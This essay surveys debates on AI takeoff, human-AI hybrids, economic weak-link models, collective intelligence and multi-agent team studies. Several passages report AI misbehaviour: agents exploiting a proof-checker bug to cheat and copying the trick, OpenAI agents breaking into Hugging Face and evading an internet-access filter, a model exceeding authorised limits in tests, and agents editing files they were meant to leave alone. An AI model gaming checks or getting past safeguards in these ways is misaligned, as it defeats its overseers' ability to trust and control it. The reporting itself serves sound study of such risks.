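The formula is less informative than it looks, because recalcitrance can only be calculated by dividing effort by improvement, and both are hard to measure. AI has also received enormous effort, so its fast progress doesn't by itself show that software is easy to improve. The two routes also overlap, since better software could help an organisation's members find out who knows what. Bostrom's case is stronger on the limit of human speed, since no reform makes people read or decide a thousand times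 faster.

### Numbers and copies

In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) still listed computer networks and their users as a route to superintelligence. He thought people with cloud computing were already changing intellectual life radically. But he conceded that even the best networks could connect only a few billion people, and that machines had much more room to grow. He hoped the network route would at least let something like humanity guide what came next.

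Genewein and colleagues estimate how much the effective computing power available for AI might grow. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, investment in hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of AI software by three. Together, these give annual growth by a factor of 11.25, which they round down to ten. After ten years at that rate, ten billion copies of an AI could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. They don't assume that investment can keep growing this fast. Even without that growth, they expect the computing cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years.

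A larger group does better only if its members can combine their work, and Yudkowsky thinks people do this badly. His example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move, with advice from strong young players. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, although Yudkowsky estimates that the team had about ten thousand times as many synapses as he did. A player who had analysed a position could not copy that state of mind to a hundred others and had to explain the analysis in words.

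The game is weak evidence, because most voters were not strong enough players to add much. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and accepted that this substantially weakened the example. He also notes that the team played far better than its best individual members, which counts in favour of connecting people.

Yudkowsky claims more broadly that science gains very little from extra scientists. He suspects the causes are bureaucracy, duplicated learning and the years each person needs in school, all of which an AI might avoid. But he also considers that discoveries may have to build on one another in order, in which case a million AI researchers would also have to wait for one another's results. The argument for machines depends on the causes being human limitations rather than the nature of science, and Yudkowsky admits that the sociology of science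 is not his field.

### How machine groups could be organised

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, first published in June 2026 and since revised, explains what copying would change. Copies of an AI can start with the same memories as well as the same code. They can also pool what they learn afterwards, whereas a company has to train its employees one at a time. Training makes small adjustments to a model's internal numbers, and identical copies can average their adjustments so that each benefits from the experience of all.

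Genewein and colleagues also expect such a group to need fewer layers of managers than a human firm, as Tomašev and colleagues did for networks of agents. In an invented example, slow communication limits each human manager to following ten others, so a firm with 10,000 workers needs four layers of managers. If each step up loses a fifth of the important detail, only about 41 per cent reaches the top. An AI chief executive that could follow all 10,000 workers directly would receive 80 per cent. Bandwidth therefore affects the quality of an organisation's decisions as well as their speed.

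The researchers don't claim that machine groups will always work well. Larger groups need more coordination, which could quickly cancel the benefit of extra members. Human groups also gain from members with different skills, and nobody knows how far copies of one model can gain in this way.

Fast sharing also spreads bad ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents warned their peers, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. The experimenters thought a way to punish cheats or call in a human would have contained the problem. A person could be useful in that role, but so could an AI referee with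 the authority to act.

### Whether people would still add anything

A machine can outperform every human organisation without outperforming every hybrid. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. It must also be about ten times faster. They consider a second definition, "human obsolescence", under which the system does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping. They decide not to use it, partly because it could be a much higher bar if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the superhuman range. But the view that machines alone will overtake any hybrid requires a machine to meet this second definition, because until then a team of people and that machine still does better than the machine alone.

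Genewein and colleagues make no forecast about how such mixed groups will perform. They leave open how to manage large differences in members' intelligence and bandwidth, and how a mixed group could recover after false beliefs spread through it. They also ask how people could steer a very large group of agents that works at superhuman speed and produces more than anyone could read.

Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier" that might give people an intellectual role. AI systems learn mostly from human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw data. A model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the science known before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the barrier is real, people could supply the new concepts while machines worked out the consequences. Genewein and colleagues look for other remedies, such as systems that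 learn by interacting with the physical world. The barrier is still a hypothesis, and a hybrid that relied on it would depend on a weakness that AI researchers are trying to fix.

The best reply to this view is that people supply goals, trust, legal standing and access to the physical world, even if they aren't cleverer than machines at anything.

Vinge paraphrases the writer David Brin's suggestion that computers could provide the processing power while the organic part of the mind provided "desire, setting goals and aims". Genewein and colleagues also point out that a superintelligence will not produce results people find worthwhile without human involvement. But people can set a goal without doing any of the work, as when a town orders a bridge and leaves the engineering to others. They are a working part of a hybrid only if the work keeps needing information that they alone have, such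 as whether a new treatment leaves them feeling better. That is true of much work done for people's benefit, but much less true of designing faster chips or better AI, which matter most for a takeoff.

Trust and legal standing could keep people involved after their skills are no longer needed. A court can punish a negligent doctor or company director but has no comparable way to punish a program, so patients and regulators have reason to want a person's signature. But a signature only makes someone accountable. It does not make the system more capable, and legislators can change the rules that require it. It also provides less assurance as the work gets harder for people to judge. Genewein and colleagues expect human evaluation of superhuman systems to become impossible, at least at the speed required. They add that states that adopt powerful technologies tend to gain ground on those that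 resist. A country that insisted on signatures would therefore be under pressure to drop them.

Vinge also suggests keeping people as a backup, since disasters can happen to any kind of being and machines might never overcome some of their weaknesses compared with living things. That is a sensible reason for a machine civilisation to keep people, but they would add nothing to its capability as a backup until the machines failed.

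An AI that can't handle equipment can't do an experiment, however well it reasons. Yudkowsky doubts that this will protect people's role for long. Every minute on a large telescope or particle accelerator is booked, but most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep. In most fields, then, researchers limit the pace of work, and the equipment could do more. If thinking became much faster, equipment would become the limit, and more money would go into building faster machines for handling things. He accepts that building such machines takes longer than writing a better algorithm. Until they exist, an AI will need people to carry out its experiments.

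## The view that human and physical bottlenecks keep change gradual

An AI that depends on people to carry out its experiments can go no faster than they do. Many economists and some computer scientists think almost every complicated process has slow steps like this, and that these steps will keep the effects of AI gradual for decades. This isn't because they doubt AI itself. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, and asks what would happen if machines could do every task people do. He thinks growth could well speed up, but that most of the gain would not come until machines had taken over nearly all the slow steps.

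### Weak links

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument by the managing editor of the journal that published it, says that economic growth depends less on how fast AI improves than on what else limits growth. It applies the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of economic development, in which one bad step can ruin the work of many good ones. Kremer drew on the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which better engines would not have prevented because the cause was rubber seals called O-rings that turned brittle in the cold and leaked.

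Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, turned the idea into a growth model. Output requires many tasks, all of them necessary, and people do each task until it is automated. The model reproduces Baumol's cost disease, in which sectors with fast-rising productivity make cheaper products and shrink as a share of total spending, so the slower sectors come to dominate. Farming's share has shrunk this way in rich countries. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

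If firms automate a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero. In the model, growth nevertheless settles at a steady rate, and people still earn about two thirds of all income because the machines' products have become so cheap. The economy remains a hybrid, since it would produce nothing without people. Automating research in the same way raises the growth rate, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks, but growth doesn't explode unless machines take over every task.

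Even then, Aghion and colleagues see two possible obstacles. Good ideas may get harder to find, and an AI that searches better than a person still can't find ideas that don't exist. Natural laws also limit some essential inputs. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, because physics limits how much heat they can turn into work.

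### How far one input can replace another

The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0.5 and AI work becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to human work, a firm that can choose freely will use about 5 per cent more AI for each person. The elasticity is very high between two brands of petrol and zero between left and right shoes.

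A small example shows why the value 1 is so important. Two equally weighted tasks contribute to one result, E. People do one of them at level 1, and AI does the other at level A:

E = (½·1^ρ + ½·A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ sets the elasticity, through σ = 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = −1, σ is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to E = 2/(1 + 1/A). An AI a hundred times as good as the people then gives an E of 1.98, and no AI can raise E above 2, because 1/A can't fall below zero. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and E approaches the square root of A. In that limit, the same AI gives an E of 10, and E has no upper bound as the AI improves.

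| AI's level, A | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, the people are the input worth improving. At σ = 0.5 and A = 100, doubling the people's level raises E from 1.98 to 3.92, while multiplying the AI's level by ten thousand raises E only to just under 2.

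### What the models predict

*Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour across the economy mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. As further evidence, they note that the share of American business income that goes to computing rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably spend a growing share of their income on it.

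They then ask what would happen if machines did some part of the economy's work infinitely well. If that part accounts for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the economy, so perfect software adds less than 1 per cent to output. Jones and Tonetti put all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, at a third of the economy. By their calculation, infinite productivity there adds 18 per cent to output (19 with less rounding). At an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on a parameter that nobody has measured for this kind of AI. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so it counts no contribution elsewhere from the people who used to do the cognitive work. In practice, many would move into the remaining jobs and raise output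 further.

In the full model, automation spreads over time and speeds up the research that makes further automation possible. If machines keep improving at their past rate across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

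In the slower version, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for good. An economist in 2075 therefore couldn't tell from the growth figures which outcome to expect.

The historical half of the paper relies on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks firms had automated in each period. In the main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business, but halving the automation rate taken from the tool's answers cuts that minimum to 0.1 points.

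Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040 because it expects earlier automation than Jones considers. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes weak links. Jones's model uses a single process of automation for goods and for research, so it can't represent the case most takeoff forecasters have in mind, in which a laboratory automates its own research years before the rest of the economy catches up.

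### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect change to take decades, but more because of institutions than production. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "normal" to describe technologies that change the world through a slow process that people can influence, including ones as important as electricity and the internet.

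The process has four stages. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the argument, illustrates them with programming:

1. Invention produces a new method or capability, such as large language models.
2. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. Early adopters use the product, for example to make simple apps of their own.
4. Society adapts its organisations, laws and habits. At this stage, software might become so cheap that everyone has programs made just for them.

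Different things slow each stage. A product has to be reliable enough to sell and safe enough to use, and an organisation has to rearrange its work before it gets much benefit. A large improvement in models' abilities may therefore change little for years. Narayanan adds that tests of models don't show whether products built on them are useful.

In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to self-improving AI. They write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, improving a model doesn't authorize it to run a hospital. But the words "should be" make this partly a recommendation. External limits slow AI down only while people keep them in place, and a company in a hurry may have good reasons to remove them.

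AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the strict speed limits. Some evidence from workplaces supports it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) discusses "secret cyborgs", employees who use AI to do much more work without waiting for their employer to adopt it, and who hide this from their managers. But an employer that doesn't know about the AI can't reorganise around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects to come from reorganisation.

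### Four kinds of bottleneck

Bottlenecks differ in how long they are likely to last and in how much they would slow AI research, as opposed to the economy.

Limits on experiments and computing power bear most directly on takeoff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research and compares gains in software efficiency to population growth, because they let the same chips run more automated researchers. In this model, if AI systems become more capable but need just as much computing power to run, the number of automated researchers stays fixed and progress can't keep growing exponentially. Progress also slows if the share of research that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

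Other experiments have to take place in the real world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes her co-author Narayanan's point that a self-driving car has to encounter failures on real roads before it can learn from them. Developers have to wait for that data, and other people may not want to be test subjects. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles, a hundred cars each driving a hundred miles a day will encounter it about once every hundred days. A better AI may learn more from each failure or practise in a simulator, but the real failures won't come sooner without more cars.

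**Slow adoption by organisations** delays the benefits of AI in hospitals, government offices and factories. It slows AI laboratories much less, because their staff build the tools and can change their own procedures quickly. Slow adoption by customers could still limit the money available for chips. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs but still doesn't expect a fast takeoff, so not everyone who doubts a fast takeoff thinks AI spreads slowly.

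Law or custom reserves some tasks for people. Jones and Tonetti mention running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sport. Spectators probably wouldn't pay to watch machines play football, however well they played. Such tasks could give people work indefinitely, but AI research doesn't depend on them. Human checking of AI's work, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the ultimate weak link, does hold research back, but only while laboratories choose to keep checking.

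**Deliberate slowdowns.** In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) described a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which went ahead on 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Anthropic had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed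 within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses show that laboratories will sometimes give up speed for safety, even with competitors close behind. But the pauses were short. Two weeks is less than 4 per cent of a year, and a laboratory would have to pause for six months a year to halve its pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the whole industry pace itself. Stratechery's *Technology and Society* calls the proposal unrealistic and more about political control of AI. If more capable agents cause more incidents, laboratories may pause more often as AI improves, but the pauses so far span only a few months, which is too short to establish a pattern.

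### Whether bottlenecks get automated

Critics of the gradual view reply that a bottleneck attracts the money and talent that remove it. If one human step holds back a process worth billions, a machine that can do that step is worth almost as much. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect the cognitive tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks, which adds to the pressure to automate them.

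*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives the reply a mathematical form. In its model, machines get better at a task as they collect data from doing it. When tasks are poor substitutes for each other, those with the least data are weak links that hold back the rest. Investment therefore goes mainly to these tasks, and machines eventually do every task. When tasks substitute for each other easily, investment may concentrate on tasks that already have plenty of data, and automation may stay confined to a few of them.

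*Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually automates every task that growth depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) responds that physical tasks may be an exception. If computing power is limited, people may keep such a task because automating it would take too much of that power. If computing power grows without limit, people are still needed only if at least one essential physical task would take infinite computing power to automate. That condition is very strong, because human bodies already do these tasks on modest amounts of energy. It is hard to see why a machine never could, unless the task by definition requires a person.

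The two-task example shows how much the size of the human share matters. Suppose AI takes over more of the tasks, does them perfectly, and the people it replaces move to the tasks that remain. The highest possible value of E then rises quickly:

| People's share of the tasks | Highest E, σ = 0.3 | Highest E, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 8 |
| 5% | 36 | 200 |
| 1% | 360 | 5,000 |

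When people do only 1 per cent of the tasks, they still set the limit, but that limit is hundreds or thousands of times the starting level. Weak links therefore keep change gradual only if the human share of tasks also shrinks slowly. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, it fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, halving about every 40 years. At σ = 0.3, that rate raises the limit by about 2.5 per cent a year, close to ordinary economic growth. If the share halved every five years, the limit would rise by about 22 per cent a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also identifies the speed of automation as the crux when it contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with that of Davidson and colleagues, whose model allows a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

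The estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 describe capital and labour in whole industries, so it is harder to say how replaceable the inputs to AI research are. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine that can do a task replaces people at it perfectly, but one task is a poor substitute for another. If AI research follows that pattern, AI can replace a laboratory's programmers, but more programming can't replace a training run. Computing power is partly replaceable, since better software can get the same result from fewer chips. Human judgement about which experiments to run may be as replaceable as programming. If it isn't, people will remain a bottleneck in AI research for as long as the economists expect them to remain one in the economy.

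### Connectivity and bandwidth

In the weak-links models, every task contributes to one total, regardless of who can exchange information with whom. More bandwidth helps only the tasks held back by a lack of information. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve a huge set of equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which equations are worth solving, and a faster link to the computer would do little to help with that decision.

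Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on connections with users, because products improve through contact with the people who use them. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If useful progress needs feedback from millions of users, a well-connected company learns faster than an isolated one, but it has to wait for those users to try products, complain and change their habits.

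Weak links could also make AI more dangerous well before it makes people much richer. An attacker would need to find only one weak point, while large economic gains from the same AI would require improvements almost everywhere. Jones warns that damage to a single link can cause great harm, and gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

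## Whether more connection makes a group more capable

The network view depends on who can exchange information with whom, which the weak-links models leave out. Evans and colleagues claim that transformative intelligence has always come from social organisation. If so, groups should generally become more capable as they gain members and links. Researchers have looked for this effect among islanders, laboratory volunteers and scientists, and more recently in teams of AI agents. They have often found it, but it is usually much smaller than the number of possible links would suggest, and extra links sometimes make a group perform worse.

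### Population size

Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring theory, made a simple argument that larger populations invent more in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and anyone can use an invention without using it up. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many inventions, and each person benefits from all of them. Korotayev and colleagues later used his equation for technology, dT/dt = cNT, to explain world population.

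Kremer pointed to five regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. When Europeans began to reconnect them around 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had by far the most people and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, had died out. This order fits the model, but five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from other causes. Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which would have raised both its population and its technology.

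Modern research fits Kremer's model less well. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Kremer's equation implies that 18 times as many researchers should make progress 18 times as fast, but the doubling time had stayed about the same.

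### The Tasmanian case

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, used Tasmania to argue that a group can lose technology by losing contact with other people. In his model, every learner tries to copy the best toolmaker. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger group is more likely to produce one of those. The average skill changes in each generation by

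β(0.577 + ln N) − α

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much the copies vary. A group needs about 616 people to keep the skill if α is seven times β, about 1,670 if it is eight times, and about 4,550 if it is nine times. A group that shrinks or becomes isolated can therefore lose its hardest skills even if its members are no less clever than before.

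This effect is much weaker than Kremer's because it is logarithmic. Growing from 1,000 people to 2,000 helps as much as growing from one million to two million.

Tasmania had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, and they used only about two dozen kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians on the nearby mainland had hundreds more. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and ate fish but gave up both roughly 4,000 years ago. Henrich concluded that the island's population was too small to maintain the more difficult skills.

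Another anthropologist, Dwight Read, replied in 2006 that the simple tools suited Tasmanian conditions, and that hunter-gatherers' tools generally depend on how risky their food supply is. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected to the models' assumptions and argued that the archaeological evidence doesn't support them. One doubtful assumption is that everyone can identify and learn from the best toolmaker. Evidence from a single island also can't establish whether people stopped fishing because they forgot how or because they found better food.

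Better evidence comes from comparing several islands. In *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of fishing tool in ten Pacific societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations tended to have more kinds of tool, but Hawaii had only five to six times as many as Malekula despite having 250 times the population.

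Experiments can rule out differences in climate and food. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 people play a computer game in which they learned to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The larger groups lost less knowledge and improved their designs more often. In *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (2014), Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had ten successive "generations" of five volunteers recreate a picture with unfamiliar software. Results improved across generations when volunteers could learn from all five members of the previous generation, but not when they could learn from only one.

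Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) call a population that learns in this way a "collective brain". They argue that it invents faster when more people can learn from one another, when they copy accurately and when they differ. The first and last conditions can conflict, because people who constantly see one another's work may become more alike.

### Partial and intermittent contact

Derex and Boyd (2016) tested that conflict in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*. Groups of six players combined ingredients to invent a remedy for an imaginary virus. Two separate lines of development led to good remedies, and the best ones required combining results from both. Players in fully connected groups could see everyone's discoveries, so they tended to copy the first success and neglect the other line. Partly connected groups, which were split into subgroups with limited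 contact, kept more variety and produced more complex remedies.

The result is convincing for problems like this one, but the game rewarded groups that kept pursuing two separate approaches. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, had groups of 16 search a map for the best place to drill for oil. They expected the task to favour networks that spread information slowly, but faster networks did better. An earlier simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) suggests how both results could be right. Its 100 simulated problem-solvers did better at first in fast networks but then settled on a mediocre answer, while those in slow networks eventually found a better one. The best network may therefore depend on how much time the group has.

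A group can also vary its contact over time. In *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three the travelling salesperson problem, in which each person looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Members saw one another's routes in every round in some groups, only in some rounds in others, and never in the rest.

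Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made people less likely to find the shortest one. Isolation had the opposite effects. Groups with intermittent contact had about the same average quality as groups in constant contact, and found the shortest route about as often as isolated people. Their routes improved most when they saw one another's work after a period apart.

Bernstein and colleagues found that software can narrow people's search even when they work alone. People who could save their best route and reload it later got better results on average but explored less, much as people did under constant contact. This is a problem for Heylighen's version of the global brain, because his rules continuously strengthen whichever links people already use. A network built on those rules might need to hide popular answers for a while.

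### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. In their studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. A single factor accounted for over 40 per cent of the differences between groups, and it predicted how well the groups did on a later, harder task.

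Members' individual intelligence was only weakly related to the factor. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, took turns evenly in conversation, and included more women. This suggested that how a group works matters more than how clever its members are.

In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) got a very different result. *Smart Groups of Smart People* reports that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences in group performance, and that turn-taking and the number of women made no detectable difference. Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis (2016) found no general factor in groups that communicated by computer, although another team had found one online. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the support for a general factor was weak.

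The largest analysis so far, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl and colleagues, 2021), combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found a general factor of collective intelligence and concluded that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than individual skill did. Woolley and Malone co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check, but its size makes the factor hard to dismiss completely.

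Even if the factor were well established, it would do little to support the network view. It describes why some small groups do better than others, but not what happens when a group grows from five members to five thousand. A group could also score highly on the factor and still do worse than its best member working alone.

### The cost of each link

A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so 10 people have 45 and 100 have 4,950. Suppose every pair needs five minutes a week to keep each other informed. Each person then spends 45 minutes a week on this in a group of 10, eight and a quarter hours in a group of 100, and more than 41 hours in a group of 500, which leaves no time for the work itself.

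The engineer Fred Brooks used the same arithmetic in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. Most organisations avoid the problem by leaving out most of the links. If 100 people report to one coordinator, they need only about 99 links, and everyone except the coordinator spends five minutes a week on their one link. But the coordinator then limits what the rest can learn from one another.

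Scientists have nevertheless moved towards larger teams. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) studied 19.9 million papers and found that the average team in science and engineering had grown from 1.9 authors to 3.5 over about five decades. Papers by teams received more citations than papers by individuals. The extra members may not have caused the higher citation counts, since larger teams have more colleagues who might cite them, and strong projects may attract more people.

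Large teams may be better at some kinds of research than others. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They counted a work as disruptive if later works cited it without citing the work it built on. Small teams produced more disruptive work, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. Other researchers dispute this measure because missing citations can distort it. The difference may also arise because large teams take on problems that need a lot of equipment. The pattern still fits the laboratory experiments, and it is a useful caution about the network view, of which Evans later became a leading advocate.

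### Small teams of AI agents

AI agents can exchange long messages in seconds, so maintaining links should take them less time than it takes people. Researchers can also put the same model in several teams, which nobody can do with a person.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of up to four. (Yubin Kim, the first author, isn't the Kim who led the societies-of-thought study.) They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in four kinds of team:

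- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their results without checking them.
- In centralised teams, a coordinator divided the work and reviewed it.
- In decentralised teams, every agent could discuss the work with every other.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct contact between members.

A team and a single agent had the same total limit on steps, so each team member had fewer steps to itself.

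| Task | Single agent's success | Best team's success | Change across the four kinds of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. In the Minecraft game, a single agent can make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. When a centralised team split these steps among different agents, they used much of their budget telling one another things they could all already see.

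On average, the teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but results varied widely. Teams tended to help less, or do harm, when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, perhaps because there was less room to improve. This threshold is only a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explains just over a third of the variation in new cases. Office tasks were a partial exception, with decentralised teams doing slightly better than a single agent that already succeeded 63 per cent of the time.

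Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the agents' records, the extra work caused by coordination failures, rather than how often the final answer is wrong. Teams gave wrong final answers about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Error amplification had no clear effect on performance after allowing for the teams' other features.

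Checking agents' work should matter more as a group grows. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives a limit for agents that do separate parts of a job, where one bad part spoils the result. Without an effective reviewer, the chance of failure rises roughly in proportion to the number of agents while that chance is small. If each agent makes a mistake 2 per cent of the time, ten agents spoil about 18 per cent of jobs and a hundred spoil about 87 per cent. If a reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten, the figures fall to about 2 and 18 per cent. A group with this reviewer can therefore be about ten times larger at the same risk, but it still faces the limit.

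Newer experiments show how much task size matters. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), agents planned routes for robots that had to avoid one another. Three agents working separately on the whole problem usually finished first, in about four and a half minutes, compared with seven for a coordinating team. The team found the best plans, however, and had fewer very long runs than a single agent. When the researchers added a second floor, the single agent struggled, while the team slowed down less because its members could search both floors at once.

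Better organisation can also improve results on long tasks. *AutoSwarm* (2026) defines what each agent is responsible for, what counts as finished work and who reviews it. This raised the success rate on long command-line tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points over baseline agents with three models. These figures are averages of only two runs, and one model's agents also made more changes to files they were supposed to leave alone.

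### Speed and capability in large swarms

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which the benefit of extra agents levelled off or reversed as agents repeated one another's work and spent more effort on coordination. Most early experiments, including those of Kim and colleagues, used models trained mainly to work alone. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, said earlier reasoning models lost concentration when messages arrived. The losses in the 2025 study may therefore be partly due to the models' lack of practice at working with other agents.

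Trained swarms still seem to run into diminishing returns. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 showed the biggest gain in going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did much better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the largest group's advantage was mostly speed.

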